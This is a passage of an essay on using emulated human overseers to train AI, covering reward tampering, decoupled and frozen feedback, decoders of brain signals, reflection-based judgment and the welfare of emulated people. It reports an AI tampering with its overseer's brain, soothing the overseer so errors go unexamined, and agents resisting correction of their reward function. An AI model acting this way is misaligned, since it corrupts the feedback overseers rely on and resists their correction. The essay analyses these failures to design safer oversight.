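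The corruption depends on what the AI did, not on what it asked about. If the AI tampers half the time, the corruption averages 5 for both questions, so the honest letter scores 6 and tampering scores 5. The letter still scores 1 higher, even though the accountant never noticed any tampering.

The experimental results largely matched the theory. In one task, an ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes, while two decoupled agents did so in 6% and 12%. An agent that couldn't affect its feedback at all still disturbed the relevant objects in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. In these experiments, the approval came from a program that always had the correct answer.

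The method assumes that tampering raises every reading equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is too strong an assumption for many real settings, and it is especially doubtful for a brain. Persuasion makes people approve of particular things, and a change to a brain could do the same. Suppose the AI alters the accountant so that the extra 10 points apply only to questions about tampering. If it does this with probability p, tampering scores 10p on average and the letter scores 1. Training favors the letter while p is below 10%, but above that, each round makes tampering more common. Decoupling might therefore prevent an AI from learning to tamper but fail to stop one that already tampers often.

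In a simpler arrangement, the emulated accountant could judge every proposed action before the AI carries it out, which would take far too long with a living person. The accountant would then score any plan to edit their brain before the edit happened. This works for actions such as changing a file, but not for a manipulative letter, because the accountant would have to read the letter to judge it.

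Both arrangements require the accountant to judge an action from a description, which may suit stated judgments better than brain readings. A person can work out that a plan is bad without feeling much about it. The unease that made the brain worth reading might appear only when the accountant sees the wrong figure.

### Recorded and frozen overseers

Trainers could also let the AI influence the overseer but discard the result, using only readings recorded before training began. The AI can't have affected these recordings, but they can't capture the overseer's reactions to new work.

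A frozen overseer avoids that limitation. The operators restore the same saved state before each letter, so the accountant reacts to the new letter but keeps no changes from earlier ones. Suppose each page of the AI's writing makes the accountant slightly fonder of the AI and raises later readings by 0.01. Over 400 one-page letters, the readings would rise by 4 points if the accountant remembered them, but by no more than 0.01 if the accountant were frozen. The AI therefore gains nothing by trying to build up the accountant's fondness from letter to letter.

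The drawback is that a frozen accountant's knowledge goes out of date. Tax rules and clients' circumstances change, but every copy still believes it is the day of the saved state. The trainers could include a briefing with each letter, but somebody has to write it, and it lengthens the session. At some point they will want to replace the saved state with a newer one.

The AI might have a reason to resist that replacement. Everitt and colleagues studied agents that judge the future by their current reward function, which is roughly what training on a frozen overseer aims for. Such agents have no reason to seize control of the reward function, but they may have a reason to preserve it. In the grid example, an agent that anticipates how a correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks, while an agent that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user and ends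 up collecting diamonds. Trainers who expect to update their accountant would want the second kind, although it wouldn't protect the saved state from accidents either.

This result assumes that the reward function influences the world only through the AI's actions. The assumption fails if the accountant also signs letters and sets fees, because the AI might then want to alter the accountant to influence the fees. The copies that judge the AI's work should therefore have no other job.

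### An overseer the AI never met

Freezing prevents all learning, including the kind the trainers want. They want to know how the accountant would judge the work today if the AI had never influenced them. This matters because, when an AI learns its reward from a person while it acts, the person's feedback becomes something to optimise, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains. Everitt and colleagues describe a solution in which the AI pursues the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, safe policy all along. With living people, the AI can only estimate that reward function.

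The operators of an emulation could run it by making two copies of the accountant on the first day. One works with the AI, and the other spends the same months reading tax bulletins and letters by human colleagues. When the trainers need a judgment, they copy the second accountant, show the copy the AI's letter, and then delete the copy. The second accountant keeps up with the law and can learn from experience, but has no history with the AI.

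This takes more computation than a frozen copy, since the second accountant has to live through all those months. The separation is also incomplete. If the AI's letters change how clients behave, or if other firms start copying its neat tables, the AI will eventually influence the second accountant indirectly. The first accountant may also have learned true and useful things from working with the AI that the second would not know, such as which of its phrases tend to hide a guess.

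None of these arrangements limits how much trust the AI can build within a single session. If a frozen accountant reads a 400-page audit report, the AI has the whole report to win them over, and by the last page the bonus is back to about 4 points. The trainers could give each page to a fresh copy of the accountant, but then no copy would notice that the total on page 90 contradicts the table on page 12.

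## Deciding when to read the brain and when to ask the person

Guarding the accountant's brain is worth the trouble only if reading it gives the trainers something the accountant couldn't tell them. An operator can find out what the accountant thought of page 90 by decoding the log, or by stopping to ask the accountant.

### Two conditions for preferring brain data

Mineault and colleagues give two situations where collecting neural data would beat collecting behaviour. Either behaviour can't supply the information at all, or the brain supplies it more cheaply per bit. For living volunteers, cost is a high bar. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across a wide range of languages, and a separate estimate caps many overt behaviours at about 10. (The two estimates count information differently, which is how speech can exceed the cap.) The roadmap compares these with the best rates that researchers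 have reported for decoding human brains:

| Method | What researchers decoded | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting, speech, cursor movements | 6.6 to 13.3 |
| fMRI | Text, images | 3.2 to 7.0 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.3 |
| EEG with flickering targets | Free spelling | 16.9 |
| Near-infrared light | One of three categories | 0.08 |

The 16.9 figure comes from displays where each letter flickers differently, so the decoder can tell which one the person is looking at. This helps people type but reveals little about what they value. Implanted electrodes reach 10 bits per second, and fMRI comes within a factor of two, but a scanner needs its own room, technicians and coolant, while people on crowdsourcing sites will rate things for very little money. Donoso likewise grants that using neuroimaging just to recover text or speech would make little sense, since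 both are far cheaper to collect directly.

Ratings use hardly any of the bandwidth that behaviour offers. If the accountant takes four minutes to read two letters and pick one, she provides one bit, or about 0.004 bits per second. One minute of spoken explanation would carry more than 2,000 bits. So behaviour seems too narrow a channel partly because people are asked only to click A or B.

Rates also don't measure what the bits are about. In the earlier example, an unease circuit responds to 90% of letters with a wrong figure and 30% of the rest, and one letter in twenty has a wrong figure. Recording whether the circuit responded yields about 0.9 bits per letter, but only about 0.05 of a bit concerns the figure. The rest concerns bad news and other things that bother an accountant. A careful look at the client's file that settled whether the figure is right would give about 0.29 bits, more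 than five times what the circuit's response gives about the figure.

Emulation makes both methods much easier to use. Reading the brain only requires running a decoder on the activity log that the emulation has already produced. Asking requires running the emulation for longer. If an emulated accountant takes two minutes to read a letter and one minute to talk about it, asking adds 50% to the computation, which is a modest amount for an answer in words.

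The other condition becomes harder to judge. The log contains far more than any scanner could record, but operators can also ask questions that nobody could ask a living accountant. They can copy the accountant at the moment the unease begins, take away the queue of letters, and ask what is wrong. Much of what a living person would never have mentioned then becomes available through behaviour. The case for brain readings is strongest for what remains, which is mostly on the roadmap's list of hard cases: moral judgments and complex emotions that people struggle to label, social intuitions they can't explain, and states they might hide, such as insincere flattery.

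### Letting the person think for longer

Trainers could also use the computation to give a copy of the accountant a day to think, with the letter, the client's file, the tax code and a colleague to argue with, and then ask for a verdict. The AI would train on that verdict, so trainers wouldn't need a decoder.

This is a modest version of what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* applies it to a single person by defining the value of a possible world as how good that person would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. Nobody has to write down the person's values as long as the process that would reveal them is well defined.

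Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a process exactly. It starts with a mathematical model of one person, defined as the simplest model that fits recorded data about them. The definition places this hypothetical person in a simulated environment with an unlimited computer, where they can make the place pleasant, create companions, and think for as long as they like. The process eventually outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize it. The person can make the number depend on what the AI does in the real world, so that it is higher when the AI does what they have decided is good. Nobody runs this process, so the AI has to reason about what the output would be, much as a chess player can see that a position is won without playing every line to the end.

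Christiano claimed that this might be the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without caveats would not obviously lead to disaster. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI might be unable to reason about such a definition. Suppose it contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short string that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can work back from. The definition could still pick out the same person and final number by first searching every possible dataset for the one that matches. People who knew where the hash came from could predict that the person would oppose torture, but the AI couldn't infer that from the definition. Dai suspected that raw brain data would be nearly as opaque to an AI with realistic computing power, because the AI would first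 have to build a usable model of a human being.

Christiano replied that the AI could use the models people already have of one another, or ask people directly. That reply looks better now than it did in 2012, since language models have learned much about what people think of torture. But they learned it from human writing, and a definition that works only because the AI already understands people from other sources is less self-contained than it looks. Christiano later acknowledged the concern and switched to a version built from questions that should be easier for an AI to answer.

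A working emulation avoids much of Dai's objection, because the operators can run the person and see what they conclude. But they can only run the person for so long. A day of reflection is practical and a thousand years may not be, so any claim about what the accountant would conclude after a thousand years still depends on somebody's prediction. A person confined for ten years to consider one question may also grow resentful, turn into somebody whose values the original wouldn't recognise, or begin to care more about other emulated people than about the clients. And because the operators are running the whole person, the person's biases affect the reflection too.

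Brain readings provide much more information for training per unit of computation than a day's reflection. A verdict the accountant reaches after eight hours takes as much computation as 240 two-minute readings, and a reading can also show which paragraph caused the reaction. But a reading captures what the accountant felt before thinking the matter through, and it can't reflect an argument they haven't heard or a file they haven't opened.

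The accountant can lie when asked for a considered verdict, particularly if they dislike the trainers or have worked out that an AI will act on the answer. Asking ten copies offers little protection, because copies with the same motive will probably tell the same lie. A brain reading might help as a check on the verdict, since the accountant can't easily fake the unease, though a sincere feeling can still be about the wrong thing.

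It is harder to say whether quick reactions or considered answers are more open to manipulation. A quick reaction depends heavily on wording, which an AI can shape. Given a day, the accountant has time to notice the trick and look up the figure, but a persuasive AI also has more time to influence the accountant. So reflection offers better protection only if the AI supplies only the letter, and the accountant gets the file, the tax code and the opposing arguments from other sources.

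On balance, reflection is a better standard than a brain reading, but it takes longer. When nobody has a day to think about a letter, the reading is worth using if it helps predict what the accountant would say after a day's thought.

### When the signal and the statement disagree

Suppose the accountant sees a refund that looks too large in a letter to a senior partner's favourite client, but says "fine" because the partner wants the letter sent today. The accountant's unease is a better guide than the answer. The operators restore a copy of the accountant to the moment the unease began, promise that the partner will never learn what the copy says, keep that promise, and ask again about the letter. If the copy says the refund is the problem, the trainers can penalise the AI for the refund alone. If they had put the unease straight into the reward, the AI would have lost reward for the whole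 letter and might have learned to present large refunds more soothingly. If the copy still insists that nothing is wrong, somebody can check the client's file.

Now suppose the unease rises whenever a client has a foreign surname. The accountant sincerely believes that surnames shouldn't matter and would be ashamed to see the readings. An AI that trains on them will learn whatever keeps the accountant comfortable, which might mean telling those clients less. Asking the accountant is safer, but it can still fail because people are good at finding respectable reasons for what they feel. The accountant may decide that the tone of the letter is a little off, and the trainers would then teach the AI the same prejudice along with a reason for it. Operators of an emulation can run a better check by changing only the surname and replaying the moment. If the unease goes away, they should ignore both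 the reading and the remark about tone.

Mineault and colleagues hope that researchers who could infer human reward functions might screen them, building the useful ones into AI systems and discarding those that cause aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. Somebody has to decide which reward functions to keep, and no reward function can settle that question. The natural authority on whether to keep the accountant's prejudice is the accountant's own considered view.

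Asking a smoker what they want isn't always enough, because craving can change the answer. At breakfast they say they want to quit, but a copy of them that the operators stop and question at the kiosk may well say that one more packet won't hurt. The operators therefore also have to decide when to ask, and the best guide is probably what the smoker said in advance about which of their moods to trust. The craving is still worth measuring, because an AI can use its strength near the kiosk to plan a route that avoids the kiosk. This uses the signal as a fact about the smoker, not as a score for the route.

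All this suggests using the signal to decide when to ask the person a question, rather than treating it as the answer. People who would rather count the signal directly have some good objections. This rule lets what people say override their other reactions, and people can explain away a sound doubt as easily as an unsound one. Asking also takes extra time, whereas a reading is already available for every letter. And for some qualities, reflection may add nothing. If a letter of condolence leaves its readers cold, it is a cold letter, whatever they say when asked to analyse it.

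The signal still affects training under this rule. If trainers ask only about letters that make the accountant uneasy, the AI gains by keeping the accountant calm, because its mistakes then go unexamined. Trainers can largely remove that incentive by asking about every letter that makes the accountant uneasy and a random tenth of the rest. The AI loses 1 point for a wrong figure found in the first group and 10 points for one found in the second. The expected penalty is then the same for both groups, so the AI gains nothing by soothing the accountant, as long as the questions catch mistakes equally often in each. The drawback is a noisier reward, since a few rare penalties are now very large.

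Counting the brain signal directly is reasonable for the condolence letter. When the aim is to produce a feeling, as with a joke, a lullaby or a treatment for pain, the state of the brain is close to what matters. Even then, the accountant is the right person to measure only if the letter is for the accountant. When the aim is a correct figure, a fair decision or something else that the feeling is about, asking the person should come first.

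### A test for the signal

Trainers who want to give the signal weight of its own need a way to show that it deserves that weight. Predicting the accountant's behaviour isn't enough, because even a perfect prediction includes the accountant's mistakes. Christiano argues that a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, with unlimited computing power to study it, would still leave open the question of what the person wants. The smoker's wiring diagram left the same question open. Reflection is one way to answer it, because the person gets to say which of their reactions were mistakes.

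So the signal should have to beat quick ratings at predicting what the accountant endorses after reflection. It should do this on kinds of letter that weren't used to fit the decoder, and it should still do it after an AI has trained on the signal. Trainers will be most tempted to skip the test after training.

To run the test, trainers could set aside every letter about inheritance before they begin. They train one AI on quick ratings and another on the signal, and have each write pairs of letters about inheritance. Copies of the accountant who haven't seen the ratings or the readings then spend a day on each pair and choose the better letter. With invented numbers, and 1,000 pairs behind each figure, the results might look like this:

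| Measure | Agrees with reflection before training | Agrees after an AI has trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick ratings | 72% | 66% |
| Brain signal | 80% | 61% |

The signal fails in the second column because, under optimisation, it has become a worse guide than the ratings it was meant to improve on. With that many pairs, a gap of 5 points would rarely occur by chance. Trainers who looked only at the first column would adopt the signal.

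Agreement can also drop because an AI has become so good that its two letters are almost equally good, and no measure can reliably pick the better one. The trainers should therefore also have the reflecting copies compare the two AIs' letters side by side without knowing which AI wrote which. The signal fails if the copies prefer the letters from the AI trained on ratings, whatever the agreement percentages. It also fails if its advantage appears only on familiar kinds of letter. The ratings should include a minute of spoken explanation, since trainers with the budget to run an emulation can also pay for that extra minute.

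If the copies reached different verdicts depending on which document they read first, that would count against the test rather than the signal, because the accountant would have no settled view to predict. The trainers would then have to decide the matter some other way and admit that they had.

A day per pair is a lot of time, but trainers need to run the test only occasionally. Between tests, a reward model could learn to predict the verdicts of the day-long test from the quick rating, the explanation and the brain reading. The weight it gives the reading would depend on how much the reading improves its predictions, and trainers would need to recheck that weight as the AI changes.

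### What the emulated person is owed

The test involves thousands of copies, each of whom works for a day and then stops existing, which is a lot to ask of emulated people if they have experiences.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat emulated animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes the example that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated mouse's tail. The example is about the person pinching, so it has some force even though nobody knows what the emulated mouse feels. For an emulated human, the obvious comparison is with an employee or a research volunteer.

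Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making an AI safe is in tension with treating it well if the AI merits moral consideration, which they think it does if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. Their main example is Emma, a fictional emulation that a company assembles from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing, some of it like dreaming or psychosis, before her thinking becomes coherent. The company then secretly places her in virtual situations to test her. Bradley and Saad raise ten ethical challenges to this kind of treatment, drawing on common judgments about wrongful destruction, systematic deception and inflicting suffering. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until these problems are resolved,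 but they don't claim that it is impossible to do so ethically.

Emma is the system being aligned, whereas the accountant only judges such a system. Nobody has to rewrite the accountant's goals to make a letter-writing AI safe, which removes some of the problem. But the operators still confine, monitor and delete copies of the accountant, and they also deceive them if they let each copy believe that a real client is waiting. Trainers who find the accountant prejudiced or squeamish may also be tempted to adjust the brain until it gives better readings, which would put the accountant in the same position as Emma.

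In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) starts from the definition that one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Emulated people would need almost everything from whoever runs the computer. Small children are in a similar position, but an emulated adult might stay in it for their whole existence without having agreed to it. Chomanski compares creating such a person to accepting a child who comes with an undetectable implant that lets you alter their personality or kill them. That would be permissible among perfectly just people but clearly not among cruel ones, so in practice the answer depends on what limits other people's behaviour. Chomanski favours several competing institutions over one central authority. For the accountant, that might mean a right to move to a different host.

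Consent looks simpler for the accountant than for most created minds, because the emulation remembers giving it. *Uploading Brain into Computer*, by Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), asks whether the original person could still withdraw once the emulation is running as a separate individual. It recommends a training period so that volunteers can back out before the scan, and would bar project staff and their families from volunteering because they might feel pressure to agree. It adds that the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical code for research on people, arguably also covers research on the emulation, to the extent that the emulation is identifiable human data. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* suggests that a guardian, such as a review board or an attorney, could consent for a mind that doesn't exist yet.

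None of this handles resets. Suppose the accountant agreed to the work, but one copy refuses to continue after 300 letters. The operators restore the saved state, and the next copy is willing again. Every copy consents at the start, but that consent isn't worth much because no copy can permanently resign. A better arrangement would let some copies keep their memories for months, show them a full record of what the work involves, and treat their decision to stop as binding on the saved state. The trainers would have to accept losing their overseer if those copies said no.

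Privacy is another reason to ask before reading. A person who answers a question chooses what to reveal, but the log of the same two minutes also contains a worry about money, an opinion of a colleague, and whatever else crossed the accountant's mind. Many of those thoughts belong equally to the original person, who is still alive and has the same memories. Feygin and colleagues consider confidentiality impossible for the first person to be emulated. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg also raised illegal copying and the ownership of brain scans, and asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Operators could reduce the intrusion by computing the one number they need and deleting the rest. However, the replay checks against tampering need at least the saved state, the letters and the random numbers, and anybody who has these could recreate the whole log.

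Privacy laws have begun to cover neural data, but they were written for living people. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy statutes in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's law protects information obtained by measuring the activity of a consumer's nervous system, and it defines a consumer as a natural person who lives in the state. An emulation probably doesn't qualify, so the accountant's log might be protected only where it reveals something about the original person. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that isn't binding but is closer to the accountant's situation. In it, they warn about employers who monitor workers' brains and call for explicit consent and transparency.

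The welfare problem most specific to this proposal is that trainers have to cause unease in order to read it. Suppose they fit and test their decoder on 10,000 upsetting letters, with three versions of each and 100 emulated copies of a person reading every version. That is three million two-minute sessions, or more than eleven years of continuous unease. A tax letter causes only mild unease, which some people would accept as part of a job. But if the AI's task were moderating videos of violence, or talking to people in despair, the same design would cause horror on the same scale. A reward model reduces the number of readings, but somebody still has to have the experiences it learns from. Asking is often gentler, because a person can judge from a description that a video would be horrifying.

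Operators should act on a distress reading without asking first in one case, when they are protecting the person whose brain it comes from. IEET recommends putting an emulated mind into a "sleep-mode" as soon as test equipment indicates a serious problem. An emulated accountant who has been told to be helpful may keep saying "fine" long after the readings have become alarming, and stopping the session by mistake does little harm. The operators then have to decide what to do with the paused copy, who will still be distressed on waking. Restoring an earlier state would avoid that, but the distressed copy would never wake up.
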